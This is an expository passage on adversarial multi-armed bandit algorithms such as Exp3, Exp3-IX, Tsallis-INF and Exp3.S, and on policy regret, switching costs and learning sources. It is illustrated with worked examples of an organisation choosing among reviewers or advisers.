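As a source falls behind, Exp3 cuts its probability exponentially, whereas INF cuts it in inverse proportion to the square of the distance. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, use the same inverse-square rule with losses and no uniform share. Suppose that after 10,000 questions, one of two sources has an estimated total loss 1,000 higher than the other. The loss version of Exp3, tuned for 10,000 questions, would ask the trailing source about once in 4,100 questions, and Tsallis-INF about once in 120. Importance-weighted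 estimates are very noisy for a source asked as rarely as Exp3 would ask this one, so a modest number of extra questions makes them much more reliable.

For a small pool, though, the constants matter more than the logarithm. With ten sources and 10,000 questions, INF's bound is about 2,530, nearly four times the 679 for the loss version of Exp3. Zimmert and Seldin reduced the bound to 4√(KT) + 1, or about 1,266, but this is lower than the loss version's bound only for pools of about 3,000 sources or more. Their variant with less noisy estimates has a leading term of 2√(KT), but its bound also includes 10K ln T + 16, which is more than the saving over 10,000 questions. An organisation with ten reviewers would choose Tsallis-INF for other reasons, chiefly how it behaves when the reviewers turn out to be stable.

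### When the number of questions is unknown

The formula for γ requires an upper limit on Gmax, and an organisation may not know how many questions will come. Auer and colleagues solved this with Exp3.1, which runs Exp3 in phases. It starts with γ = 1 and halves it in each new phase, which corresponds to quadrupling the guess at Gmax. At the start of each phase it resets all the weights, but it keeps adding to each source's estimated total. The next phase begins when the highest estimated total comes close to the current guess. With ten sources, the first four phases end when that total passes about 3, 34, 174 and 778.

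The expected regret of Exp3.1 is at most

10.5√(GmaxK ln K) + 13.8K + 2K ln K.

If the best of ten sources is right on all of 10,000 questions, the bound for Exp3.1 is about 5,220, roughly four times the bound for a known T. Its advantage is that it depends on the best source's total, not on the number of questions. If there are a million questions and the best source is right on only 10,000, the bound for Exp3.1 is still about 5,220, while Exp3 tuned with g = T has a bound of 12,620, which is more than the best source's total.

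A simpler approach is to guess T, run Exp3 for that many questions, then double the guess and start again. The regrets of the separate runs add up to at most about 3.4 times the bound for a known T. But each restart discards what the learner has found out about the sources. The loss version can avoid restarts by lowering its learning rate gradually, in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of the current question. Zimmert and Seldin's analysis, which includes this version of Exp3 as a special case, gives a bound of 2√(KT ln K) + 1. For ten sources and 10,000 questions, that is about 961, only 1.4 times the 679 for a known T. The loss version with a falling learning rate is the better choice unless even the best source rarely scores.

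### When a single run has to go well

All of these bounds apply to regret averaged over the learner's random draws, but an organisation usually has only one run. A small average doesn't rule out occasional bad runs. If one run in ten has a regret of 1,000, those runs add only 100 to the average.

Exp3 can have such runs because the variance of an estimated score is of order 1/p, where p is the probability of asking the source. If K is treated as fixed, the tuned γ and the lowest probability are both of order 1/√T. The variance can therefore be of order √T for one question and T^(3/2) for the whole run, which gives a standard deviation of order T^(3/4). Auer and colleagues conclude that the regret in a single run might be that large. For 10,000 questions, T^(3/4) is 1,000, whereas √T is 100. In the example with ten sources and γ = 0.037, a source that is always right but stays at the lowest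 probability throughout would answer about 37 questions. Its estimated total would average 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,650.

Their remedy, Exp3.P, adds a bonus to every source's estimated score after each question. The bonus is proportional to 1/p_i(t), so the sources the learner rarely asks get the largest bonuses. With high probability, each source's estimated total plus its bonuses is at least as high as its true total, so the learner is unlikely to give up on a good source after a run of bad luck. For any chosen failure probability δ, the regret is at most of order √(KT ln(KT/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. But the constants are large. With ten sources, 10,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7,400, which guarantees very little.

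Neu obtained a much better result with a smaller change to the loss version of Exp3. The new algorithm, Exp3-IX, has no uniform share and estimates the loss of the source it asked as

loss / (p + γ), instead of loss / p.

Here γ is a small constant and no longer an exploration rate. Neu's formula gives about 0.0034 for the ten-source example. When a source makes a mistake, its estimated loss is 1.99 instead of 2 if the learner had a probability of 0.5 of asking it, and about 228 instead of 1,000 if that probability was 0.001. The estimates are now slightly too low on average, but no single mistake can ruin a source's record. "IX" stands for "implicit exploration", since the learner treats rarely asked sources more leniently without setting aside any questions for random choice.

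With ten sources and 10,000 questions, the regret of Exp3-IX is at most about 2,450 in 95% of runs, or 0.24 per question, a third of the bound for Exp3.P. With 100,000 questions, the bound falls to 0.08 per question. Exp3-IX achieves this without uniform exploration, which researchers had widely believed was necessary for such guarantees. Neu points out that when most sources are bad, uniform exploration keeps wasting questions on them long after the learner has found the good ones.

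The high-probability bound for Exp3-IX still contains ln K. Audibert and Bubeck had removed this factor against an oblivious adversary, but they conjectured that an adaptive adversary could make it unavoidable even in the average regret. In their example, the adversary gives every source a score of 1 for the first half of the run, but the sources' estimated totals still drift apart because the estimates are noisy. In the second half, the adversary gives 1s only to the source with the lowest estimated total at the halfway point, which is the source the learner then weights least.

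Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026) proved a closely related result in *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits*. For every small enough δ and every long enough run, an adaptive adversary can force a regret of order √(KT ln(K/δ)) with probability at least δ, so no algorithm can remove ln K from high-probability guarantees against adaptive adversaries. The conjecture was about the average regret, which this theorem does not directly address.

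### When the sources may be well behaved after all

If the sources are stable, an organisation can use a simpler method. UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", is the standard one. For each source, it takes the average score so far and adds a margin that is larger the less often it has asked that source. It then asks the source with the highest sum. Its regret is of order

ln T × Σ_i 1/Δ_i,

where Δ_i is the gap in accuracy between source i and the best source, and the sum runs over the inferior sources. For fixed gaps, this grows much more slowly than √T.

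UCB is enough when each source's accuracy is constant and the questions are a fair sample. An organisation with a fixed stock of questions can sometimes arrange this by shuffling them, so that hard questions don't arrive in clusters. Software that stays the same throughout is then a stable source, but a human reviewer's accuracy may still change with fatigue or practice.

UCB has no useful guarantee against an adversary because it is deterministic. It can also fail in a much milder setting, where the gaps between sources stay fixed but all the scores rise and fall together. Suppose reviewer A is always ten percentage points better than reviewer B, at 95% against 85% on easy questions and 55% against 45% on hard ones. If B gets mostly easy questions and A mostly hard ones, B will have the higher average. Zimmert and Seldin constructed environments of this kind in which UCB's regret grew almost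 in proportion to the number of questions.

The same happened to Thompson sampling, a popular randomised method that uses a statistical model of the scores and asks each source with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Choosing at random is therefore not enough to protect a method. Unlike Thompson sampling, Exp3 also corrects each score for the probability of having observed it.

Tsallis-INF is a "best of both worlds" method, which means its regret is guaranteed to be at most of order √(KT) against any adversary and logarithmic in T if the sources are stable. Earlier methods of this type began by assuming stable sources, tested that assumption as they ran, and switched permanently to an adversarial algorithm if it failed. Tsallis-INF follows the same rule throughout, without such a test, and doesn't require T in advance.

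The proof that one rule can do both is short if the smaller terms are left out. Let p be the probability of asking an inferior source on question t. The adversarial analysis shows that the regret is at most a sum of terms c√(p/t), one for each question and inferior source, where c is a constant. If the sources are stable, the regret is also exactly the sum of the terms Δp, because each question put to an inferior source costs Δ on average. Since the regret is no larger than the first sum, it is also no larger than twice the first sum minus the second. Each term of that difference is

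2c√(p/t) − Δp,

which is at most c²/(Δt), whatever p is. Adding up 1/t over T questions gives about ln T, so each inferior source contributes about c²(ln T)/Δ.

The logarithmic guarantee takes a long time to improve on the general one. Suppose one of ten sources is ten percentage points better than the other nine. With standard importance weighting, the logarithmic bound drops below the general bound of 4√(KT) + 1 only after about 190,000 questions. The method may perform well much earlier. In Zimmert and Seldin's experiments with stable sources whose average loss was close to 0.5, the less noisy variant of Tsallis-INF came close to Thompson sampling and clearly beat UCB and Exp3. It also beat all three in the environments where the level of loss shifted.

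As Zimmert and Seldin report, Auer and Chiang proved in 2016 that no algorithm can have both the best possible regret on stable sources and the best possible high-probability bound against an adversary. The same is true of expected regret against an adaptive adversary. These results don't rule out Tsallis-INF because its guarantee is only for the weaker pseudo-regret. An organisation that cares most about avoiding a bad run has reason to prefer Exp3-IX, while Tsallis-INF suits one that expects stable sources but wants some protection in case they aren't.

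*Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret...* (Zhang, 2026) improves the adversarial guarantee when the pool contains a very good source. The regret is of order √(KL*) + K, where L* is the total loss of the best source. If the best of ten reviewers is wrong on only 500 of 10,000 questions, √(KL*) is about 71, while √(KT) is 316. The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, so these numbers show only the relative improvement. The algorithm combines the inverse-square rule with a version of Neu's cautious estimates and sets its learning rate from its losses so far, so a learner that makes few mistakes keeps a higher rate. Earlier efficient methods either had an extra logarithmic factor or required knowing T or L* in advance. Zhang's method avoids both problems, and it also has logarithmic regret when the sources are stable and one of them is strictly the best.

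### When only some rounds are corrupted

Many real pools lie between the two extremes. A reviewer may be reliable all year except for one bad week. In 2018, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme proposed a model in which the sources are stable but an adversary changes some of their scores. C is the sum, over all questions in the run, of the largest change to any source's score on that question. If the adversary turns right answers into wrong ones on 1,000 questions and changes nothing else, C is 1,000.

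The best earlier guarantee that Zimmert and Seldin cite, from 2019, added a term of order KC to the usual logarithmic regret. Tsallis-INF improves this to order

S + √(SC), where S = ln T × Σ_i 1/Δ_i,

if one source is strictly the best before the corruption. Take again one source that is ten points better than nine others, now with a million questions, so that S is about 1,240. If C is 1,000, then S + KC is about 11,200 and S + √(SC) is about 2,360, leaving out constants. The general adversarial rate, √(KT), is about 3,160. The assumption that most rounds are clean therefore improves the guarantee somewhat in this case, but if the adversary corrupts 1% of the questions instead of 0.1%, √(SC) alone is about 3,500 and the improvement is gone. The learner doesn't need to know C, and it keeps its general guarantee however large C is.

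The regret here counts the changed scores as real, which is right if the reviewer's answers were worse that week. If someone falsified the scores while the answers stayed the same, the regret measured by the true scores can be up to 2C higher. The timing of the changes also matters. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) covers a stronger adversary, who changes a score after seeing which option the learner drew.

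### Scores that arrive late or in batches

So far, the learner has seen each score before the next question arrived. In practice an organisation may check answers once a week, or a crowdsourcing platform may release its workers' results only after a quality check. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, studied learners that can change their choice only at certain times, which they don't control. In their version of the adversarial bandit, the learner has to stay with a single source for a whole batch of questions. Exp3 treats each batch as one big question, whose total loss can be as large as the number of questions in it. If the batches have lengths b_1, b_2 and so on, the bound for the loss version becomes

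√(2K ln K) × √(b_1² + b_2² + …).

With batches of one question, this bound is the usual √(2TK ln K). Equal batches of length b multiply it by √b. With ten sources and 10,000 questions, batches of ten raise the regret bound from 679 to about 2,150, and batches of 100 raise it to about 6,790. Batches ten times as long therefore need ten times as many questions in total for the same guarantee per question. Qiao and Wu proved that no algorithm can do much better, as long as no batch is too long compared with the rest.

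Because the lengths are squared, long batches add the most regret. They add much less when sources are stable, because regret then depends on how long each batch is compared with everything that came before it. If each batch is twice as long as the previous one, the learner always has about as much past data as there are questions in the next batch, and its regret against stable sources stays close to the usual rate. Against an adversary, the same schedule leads to regret proportional to T, because the last batch contains half of all the questions and the learner has to commit to one source for all of them. An organisation that expects its sources to change should therefore not check scores less often as it gains experience.

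The bound assumes that the learner knows the batch lengths in advance and can set its learning rate accordingly. If it doesn't, it can again guess and double, but a single batch can far exceed the current guess before the learner finds out how long it is. Qiao and Wu give examples under full information in which simple doubling has regret proportional to T, although a learner that knew the lengths could keep it to order T^(3/4). Their rule chooses each new guess based on the batch lengths seen so far and achieves the same rate as a learner that knew them all in advance.

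Late scores are easier to handle if the learner can keep choosing new sources while it waits. Suppose every score arrives nine questions late. The organisation can run ten copies of Exp3 and give each copy every tenth question, so that each has its last score before its next turn. The ten bounds add up to √10 times the bound for a single learner without delay, or about 2,150 for 10,000 questions. This is wasteful because the copies don't share what they learn. A single learner can update its weights whenever a score comes in, but it must divide each score by the probability that applied when it asked the question, because the probabilities may have changed since. Zhang lists best-of-both-worlds algorithms for delayed scores by Masoudian and colleagues (2022) and by Schlisselberg and colleagues (2025).

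## When the best source changes or reacts to being chosen

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 questions and two sources. Source A scores 1 on each of the first 5,000 questions and 0 on the rest, while source B scores 0.6 on every question. Asking only A would earn 5,000 points and asking only B would earn 6,000, so B is the best fixed source. Asking A for the first half and B for the second would earn 8,000.

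The guarantee for Exp3 compares its score with B's. With γ tuned for two sources and 10,000 questions, the reward version has an expected regret of at most 309, so it earns at least about 5,690 points on average. It could meet that guarantee and still earn about 2,300 points less than the strategy that switches once.

Exp3 is slow to switch from A to B because it weights each source by its estimated total over the whole run. After 5,000 questions, A's estimated total is about 5,000 and B's is about 3,000. A's total then stops growing while B's grows by 0.6 per question on average, so B needs about 3,300 more questions to catch up. With the tuned γ of 0.009, A has about 7,900 times B's weight at the halfway point, and B gets little more than its uniform share of one question in about 220. Exp3 therefore keeps asking A until roughly question 8,300, though the exact point varies a lot between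 runs. It earns about 1,000 points in the second half, whereas asking only B would have earned 3,000.

A higher learning rate would not fix this. It makes the learner favor the leading source more strongly for a given lead, but the lead is still 2,000 points and B still closes it at 0.6 per question. The loss version lowers A's weight with each wrong answer, but on average B must still make up the same 2,000 points.

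### Exp3.S: keeping every source within reach

Auer and colleagues designed Exp3.S for this problem. It differs from Exp3 in one step. After the usual update, the learner adds the same small amount to every source's weight, namely

(eα/K) × (the total weight before the update),

where α is a second parameter, normally 1/T. In the example, each source receives about 0.014% of the total weight after every question.

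That is enough to keep a losing source from falling too far behind to recover quickly. While A is doing well, B's share of the weight settles at around 1.5%, whereas under Exp3 it drops to about 0.013% by the halfway point. Because old leads now fade, the learner can also use a higher learning rate, nearly six times that of Exp3 here. When A turns bad, B overtakes it after about 300 questions instead of 3,300. If we follow the average growth of the weights and ignore noise, Exp3.S earns about 7,600 points in total and Exp3 about 5,800.

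The formal guarantee is more cautious. It depends on what Auer and colleagues call the "hardness" of the comparison sequence, which is 1 plus the number of times the sequence changes source. The sequence A, A, C, B, B has hardness 3. Hardness is thus the number of segments with a constant source, and S will stand for it here. For any table of scores and any sequence with S segments, the expected regret is at most

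K(S ln(K/α) + eαT)/γ + (e − 1)γT.

The proof repeats the argument for Exp3 on each segment. There, ln K came from the best source starting with 1/K of the total weight. At the start of a later segment, the source that the comparison sequence switches to may have done badly until then, but the added weight guarantees it a share of about α/K. The logarithm therefore becomes ln(K/α), or ln(KT) when α = 1/T, and appears in the bound once per segment. The term eαT accounts for the added weight, and (e − 1)γT accounts for exploration and noise, as before.

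With the best γ for a known S, the bound becomes

2√(e − 1) × √(KT(S ln(KT) + e)).

The example has one switch and so two segments, which gives a bound of about 1,760. Exp3.S is therefore guaranteed at least 8,000 − 1,760 = 6,240 points, about 550 more than Exp3. With ten sources and five segments, the bound is 0.64 per question over 10,000 questions, which is nearly useless. Over a million questions, it falls to 0.08 per question.

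The number of switches in the comparison sequence matters, not the number of changes in the sources. If the same reviewer is best all year, S = 1 is enough, even if every reviewer's accuracy shifts daily.

An organisation that can't guess S can set γ to √(K ln(KT)/T), which doesn't depend on S. The same theorem then covers every sequence at once, but the regret bound grows in proportion to S rather than √S. With ten sources and a million questions, the bound per question rises only from 0.076 to 0.087 for five segments, but from 0.24 to 0.66 for 50.

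### Restarts and variation budgets

A simpler way to forget old scores is to restart Exp3 at regular intervals. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) studied this approach in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, using a model between the statistical and the adversarial one. Scores are random, and each source's expected score may change at any time, gradually or suddenly. The only restriction is that the largest change in any source's expected score from each question to the next, summed over the run, may not exceed a variation budget V.

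They compare the learner with an oracle that always asks the source with the highest expected score at that moment. In the running example, the only change is A's drop from 1 to 0, so V = 1. The oracle switches once and earns 8,000.

The length of the interval between restarts involves a choice between remembering and forgetting. More past scores make the estimates less noisy, but they may describe sources that have since changed. Suppose the learner restarts every b questions. Within each batch, Exp3 has its usual regret against the best fixed source, and there are T/b batches. A fixed source also falls short of the oracle within a batch, by at most twice the variation in that batch on each question. The total is at most about

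2.62T√(K ln K / b) + 2Vb.

The first term shrinks as batches get longer and the second grows. The best batch length is of order (K ln K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order (VK ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). In the example, the algorithm restarts about every 390 questions, and the regret bound is about 2,340.

Besbes and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in their model. Their construction divides the questions into batches of b. In each batch, one source is better than the rest by a small amount ε, and the better source is chosen anew when the next batch starts. If ε is about √(K/b), the learner can't reliably find the better source before the batch ends and it has to start again, so it loses about ε per question throughout. Choosing b so that these changes use up the whole budget V gives a regret of order (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which matches the regret from restarting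 apart from a logarithmic factor in K. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret.

Exp3.S has the better guarantee when there are a few abrupt changes. Its bound in the example is 1,760, compared with 2,340. If the run had a million questions, with A again turning bad halfway, the two bounds would be about 20,900 and 50,500. A variation budget is more informative when the best source changes often but by tiny margins. If A is always right 70% of the time and B alternates between 69.9% and 70.1% every ten questions, the oracle's sequence has about 1,000 segments, but V is only about 2, which reflects how little is lost by choosing the wrong source.

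Restarts also suit an organisation that can score only some of its answers. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) presents a version called Rexp3B, which runs Exp3 and scores answers at the start of each batch, then requests no more scores until the next batch.

### When nobody knows how often the best source will change

Tuning Exp3.S requires knowing S, and restarting requires knowing V, but an organisation rarely knows either. The kind of adversary determines whether a learner can do without them.

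If scores are random and each source's accuracy stays constant between changes, a learner can match the rate √(SKT), up to logarithms, without knowing the number of changes. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, credit this result to work from 2019 and prove that no learner can do the same against an adaptive adversary. If a learner's regret is at most of order C√(KT) against sequences with one switch, then for larger S some adaptive adversary forces regret of order (S/C)√(KT), up to the trivial maximum of T. For a learner that does as well as possible with few switches, C is a constant, so its worst-case regret with many switches is proportional to S. Exp3.S already achieves this, apart from logarithms, with the setting that ignores S. The impossibility holds even if the learner knows how many switches have happened so far.

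Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, illustrate the difficulty with an example of two sources. The first always has a loss of 1/2. The second usually has a loss of 1 but sometimes drops to 0 for a while. To catch these good spells, the learner has to keep trying the second source, which adds an extra loss of 1/2 each time that source is in its usual state. An adaptive adversary can end a good spell as soon as the learner discovers it, so the learner takes on the extra loss from exploring without ever benefiting.

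An oblivious adversary can't do that, because it has fixed the length of each spell in advance. Suppose 10,000 questions are split into 100 blocks of 100, and the second source has at most one good spell per block, lasting no more than 50 questions. In each block, the learner can either ignore the second source or try it with probability 1/10 and stay with it while it is good. If the spell lasts 50 questions, ignoring it loses 25 points compared with the best choice on every question. Exploring loses at most 10 by the same measure, so it scores at least 15 points more than always asking the first source.

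The learner doesn't know in advance which blocks those are. Qian and Wei choose between the two strategies with Blackwell approachability, a technique for controlling several regrets at once. Their full algorithm has the best possible regret rate, up to logarithmic factors, both against the best fixed source and against the best source at each moment. But it must be given the number of changes, and the scores must stay constant between changes.

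*Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) removed both conditions. Its algorithm has an expected regret of order √(SKT) × (ln T)⁴ for every S at once, on any table an oblivious adversary fixes in advance. It starts with Exp3.S at a low learning rate. On about half of the questions, chosen by coin flips, it tests small shifts of probability towards particular sources, over stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more questions. If Exp3.S is reacting too slowly, some fixed source must be doing clearly better over some stretch, and the tests will detect this. Once the measured improvement passes a threshold, the algorithm restarts Exp3.S with twice the learning rate, without estimating how many switches there were or when they happened.

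This settles a question posed in 2019, but the guarantee has no practical value yet. For 10,000 questions, (ln T)⁴ is about 7,200. Even if the unspecified constant were 1, the bound for two sources and a single switch would exceed T until T was more than a trillion. An organisation is better off with Exp3.S and a rough guess at S. A guess four times too high or too low raises the bound by only about 25%.

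### A source that turns bad because the learner trusted it

So far A has turned bad after 5,000 questions regardless of what the learner did. Now suppose that A's decline depends on the learner. If A has answered more than three quarters of the first 5,000 questions, it takes its position for granted and scores 0 from then on. Otherwise it continues to score 1. B still always scores 0.6. (A source might also plan such a decline, or misreport in order to be chosen, but that is a question of incentives.)

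Both Exp3 and Exp3.S normally give A more than 90% of the first 5,000 questions, so A turns bad and the scores are the same as before. Exp3.S earns about 7,600 points, which is a good result by ordinary regret because it is only 400 points short of the best sequence with one switch.

But ordinary regret holds the scores fixed. It counts A as scoring 0 throughout the second half, even though A might have stayed good if the learner had made a different sequence of choices.

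| Sequence | Total with the scores held fixed | Total if the learner had really followed it |
|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| B throughout | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| A for 5,000 questions, then B | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| B for 1,250 questions, then A | 4,500 | 9,500 |

The last sequence is the best of the four, because A answers exactly 3,750 of the first 5,000 questions and never becomes complacent, but it looks like the worst when the scores are held fixed. Exp3.S beats it by 3,100 points according to ordinary regret, but the organisation would have gained 1,900 points by following the sequence.

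Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to correct this. First choose a class of comparison sequences, such as all those that stay with one source. The policy regret is

Regret here is the most that any sequence in the class would have earned if the learner had followed it from the first question, minus the learner's expected total.

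In the example, Exp3.S has a policy regret of about 1,900 against sequences with one switch. For an oblivious adversary, policy regret and ordinary regret are the same, because the scores don't depend on the learner's choices.

Arora and colleagues also point out that ordinary regret rewards a perverse strategy. Suppose that asking a certain source makes every source fail on the next question. A learner that keeps asking it will have almost no ordinary regret, because it has made all the other sources do just as badly in the resulting table, without learning to choose well. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) claims that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary is adaptive. That claim is too strong for sources that react only slightly, but it fits a source like A.

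### Why low policy regret is impossible in general

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary, even if the comparison is only with fixed sources. Arora and colleagues prove this by constructing an adversary for any given learner. Whatever rule the learner uses, it asks some source Y first with a positive probability p. The adversary gives every source a loss of 0 on the first question. If the learner asked Y first, every source has a loss of 1 on all later questions. Otherwise, every source continues to have a loss of 0.

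The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1). It would have lost nothing if it had always asked any one source other than Y, so its policy regret is also p(T − 1). With two sources, it asks one of them first with a probability of at least 1/2, so its policy regret over 10,000 questions can be about 5,000 or more. Its ordinary regret is zero because all the sources always score the same.

The difficulty here is that one choice, made before the learner knew anything, had permanent consequences. Noise and missing scores did not cause it. An organisation that permanently offended its first client would face the same difficulty.

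Arora and colleagues describe another adversary, which is closer to a source that gets worse as the learner relies on it more. It simulates Exp3 and sets each source's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 would currently ask it. This pushes Exp3 towards asking all sources equally often. With ten sources, each then has a loss of about 0.1, so the learner loses about 0.1 per question indefinitely. If the learner had always asked the same source, the simulated Exp3 would have lowered that source's probability in response to its losses, and the loss per question would have gone to zero.

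### What a limited memory restores

The problem becomes easier if the effects of past choices wear off. An adversary has memory m if each score depends only on the current choice and the previous m choices. An oblivious adversary has memory 0.

Suppose A now scores 1 unless it answered all of the previous 20 questions, in which case it is tired and scores 0. A's score depends on the learner's last 20 choices, so it has a memory of 20. A learner that asks A occasionally will see it score 1 every time, but a learner that asks only A will earn almost nothing in the long run.

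Arora and colleagues deal with this by making the learner stay with its choice. The learner divides the questions into batches of b, puts every question in a batch to one source, and gives Exp3 the average score as if the batch were a single question. With batches of 120, A scores at most 20 out of 120, or 0.17 on average, and B scores 0.6, so the scores now reflect how A performs when the learner relies on it. Only the first m questions in each batch can still show the effects of the previous choice.

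Let R(J) be a bound on Exp3's ordinary regret over J questions. The policy regret of the batched version against any fixed source is then at most

b × R(T/b) + Tm/b + b,

provided that b is larger than m. The first term is the regret over T/b batches, each worth up to b points. The second is the possible distortion at the start of each batch, and the last allows for an incomplete batch at the end. With the best b, the total grows as T^(2/3) when K and m are fixed. For two sources and a memory of 20, the bound is about 0.52 per question over 10,000 questions, with batches of about 120, and about 0.11 over a million, with batches of about 550. The method also works if the learner doesn't know m, as long as the batches are long enough, but the bound is then larger.

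A learner with low policy regret can still score far below the best possible schedule. In this example, the best schedule is a rota of 20 questions for A followed by one for B, which earns about 9,800 points out of 10,000. The guarantee compares the learner only with the best fixed source, which is B, and always asking B earns 6,000. Arora and colleagues use a batched version of Exp3.S to extend their result to comparison sequences with a few switches, but the rota switches about 950 times. A learner that keeps each source for 120 questions could not follow it anyway. An organisation that knows its reviewers need breaks should schedule those breaks itself rather than rely on the algorithm to find them.

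### When switching itself has a cost

Sometimes each change of source adds to the learner's loss. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an investor who follows one financial adviser at a time, and who may have to end one contract and negotiate another to change advisers. The added loss depends only on the current choice and the one before, so this is a case of memory 1.

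Suppose the learner loses one point each time it switches sources. It can again hold a source for b questions at a time, which limits it to T/b switches but multiplies the usual regret bound by √b. With ten sources and 10,000 questions, blocks of about ten work best. The bound for the loss version of Exp3 is then about 2,150, and switching adds at most 1,000, for a total of about 3,150. Without the switching penalty, the bound was 679.

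The regret of such methods grows as T^(2/3), and Dekel and colleagues proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no learner can do better than order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Under full information, regret with switching costs still grows only as √(T ln K). For ten sources and 10,000 questions, the two rates give about 1,000 and 150, ignoring constants and logarithmic corrections. Earlier results had shown only that bandit feedback makes regret grow faster with the number of sources, but with switching costs it also makes regret grow faster with the number of questions.

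A learner may have to switch sources to find out which is better. Suppose all the scores rise and fall together at random, as they would if the questions varied in difficulty, and one source always scores a small amount ε higher than the others. A learner that stays with one source can't tell whether the source is good or the questions are easy. Only the change in score at a switch is informative, and noise hides most of it. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) show in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that when ε is of order 1/T^(1/3), the learner needs about T^(2/3) switches to identify the better source. Those switches add a total penalty of about T^(2/3), while a learner that doesn't make them loses about ε on each of T questions, which also totals about T^(2/3).

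Their proof let the common level of the scores drift outside the range from 0 to 1. If the level instead changed independently from question to question, the learner could average the noise away without switching. If it took a small random step after each question, it would drift too far. Dekel and colleagues combined the two by setting each level to an earlier question's level plus noise, where the earlier question is a power of two questions back. The level for question 180, for example, is the level for question 176 plus noise. This keeps the level within bounds, and a learner that doesn't switch learns very little from it.

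Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact rate, which is

K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) / (ln(2 + T/K))^(2/3)

up to a constant, as long as this is below T. Holding one source for each block is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's algorithm switches between two candidates at a random moment within a block and gives the most weight to the scores just before and after the switch, when the common level has had little time to change. It also makes short detours to a randomly drawn source, which are more likely after a bad score. The logarithmic factor is about 3.6 for ten sources and 10,000 questions, but the theorem leaves the constants open, so an organisation of that size can't count on a real saving over simple blocks.

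### Sources that learn only when the learner asks them

Being asked can also make a source better. A new reviewer who gets feedback on each answer improves with every question, but doesn't improve if no one asks them anything. In *Learning to Use Learners' Advice*, Singla, Hassani and Krause (2017) studied a learner that asks one source per question and sees the loss, where only the chosen source receives feedback. Their example is a website that picks discount coupons from several marketplaces, each of which is also learning what its customers like.

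They assume that each source is a competent learner, meaning that if it answered every question, its average regret against its own best way of answering would shrink at least as fast as n^(β − 1), where n is the number of questions and β is between 0 and 1. A source with nothing to learn has β = 0, and one that runs an algorithm such as Hedge has β = 1/2. The benchmark is the loss the best source would have had if it had answered every question in the best way it could have learned from the whole run.

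When sources improve by answering questions, ordinary regret doesn't measure the main danger. The source with the most potential may start badly, so the learner asks it less, and it then improves more slowly and continues to look bad. The result for sources with limited memory doesn't apply here, because what a source knows depends on every question it has answered.

Singla and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee sublinear regret without some coordination with its sources. This holds even if the adversary is oblivious and the learner knows which algorithms the sources use and sees the losses of all possible answers. Their proof needs only two sources. The first uses Hedge to choose between two ways of answering, and the second always answers in the same way. The adversary picks one of three tables at random, and the learner can't tell at first which one was picked.

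On the first table, the run goes as follows:

- In the first quarter, the learner has to ask the first source almost all the time, because it would otherwise do badly on the third table, which looks the same up to that point.
- In the second quarter, it can ask the first source on at most about two thirds of the questions, because it would otherwise do badly on the second table. The first source therefore gets no feedback on at least a twelfth of all the questions in the run.
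- From the halfway point on, the learner correctly asks the first source almost all the time. But the missing feedback has left that source with a false picture of its own record, and in the last twelfth of the run it answers in the worse of its two ways.

The learner's regret on this table is at least 0.038 per question in the long run, or about 380 points over 10,000 questions. Each of its decisions was reasonable given the information it had. The regret came from "blind spots", periods with no feedback on what was missed.

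The proposed remedy, LearnExp, sounds odd at first, since it withholds feedback from sources that need to learn. The learner selects sources in much the same way as Exp3. After asking a source with probability p, it passes on the feedback only with probability η/(Kp), where η is the exploration rate. The chance that a given source is asked and also receives feedback is then

p × η/(Kp) = η/K

on every question, no matter how much the learner currently trusts that source. Each source therefore learns from a small but fair sample of the whole run, without blind spots. The learner has to send only one extra bit per question, to tell the source whether to learn from it. An alternative that Singla and colleagues discuss is to tell each source the probability with which the learner chose it, so that the source can correct for missing questions by importance weighting.

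With LearnExp, regret grows as T^(1/(2 − β)) for a fixed number of sources. If the best source has nothing to learn, the method is the same as Exp3 and the rate is √T. The rate is T^(2/3) if the best source uses an algorithm like Hedge, and Singla and colleagues left open whether √T is possible in that case. The guarantee requires that a source learn smoothly from sparse feedback, a property they proved for a broad family of standard algorithms.

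Sources miss most of the feedback they could learn from. For ten sources, 10,000 questions and β = 1/2, the formula for η gives about 0.1 if its constant is 1. Each source then learns from about 100 questions, and the learner withholds feedback on about 90% of all answers. This may be acceptable for software that learns only from the feedback it receives. Human reviewers also learn from practice, from colleagues and from reading the questions, which the learner can't prevent, and they would probably improve faster with all the feedback. For them, a fixed training period with the same questions for everyone avoids early blind spots with less lost training, but it gives no guarantee for the rest of the run.

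## Asking several sources, or none

Until now the learner has put each question to one source and used the answer. It can also hear from all of its advisers before deciding what to do. Suppose 100 advisers each recommend one of two repairs for a faulty machine. The learner picks a repair and sees how well it works, but not how well the other would have worked. N is the number of advisers and K the number of options, so here N = 100 and K = 2.

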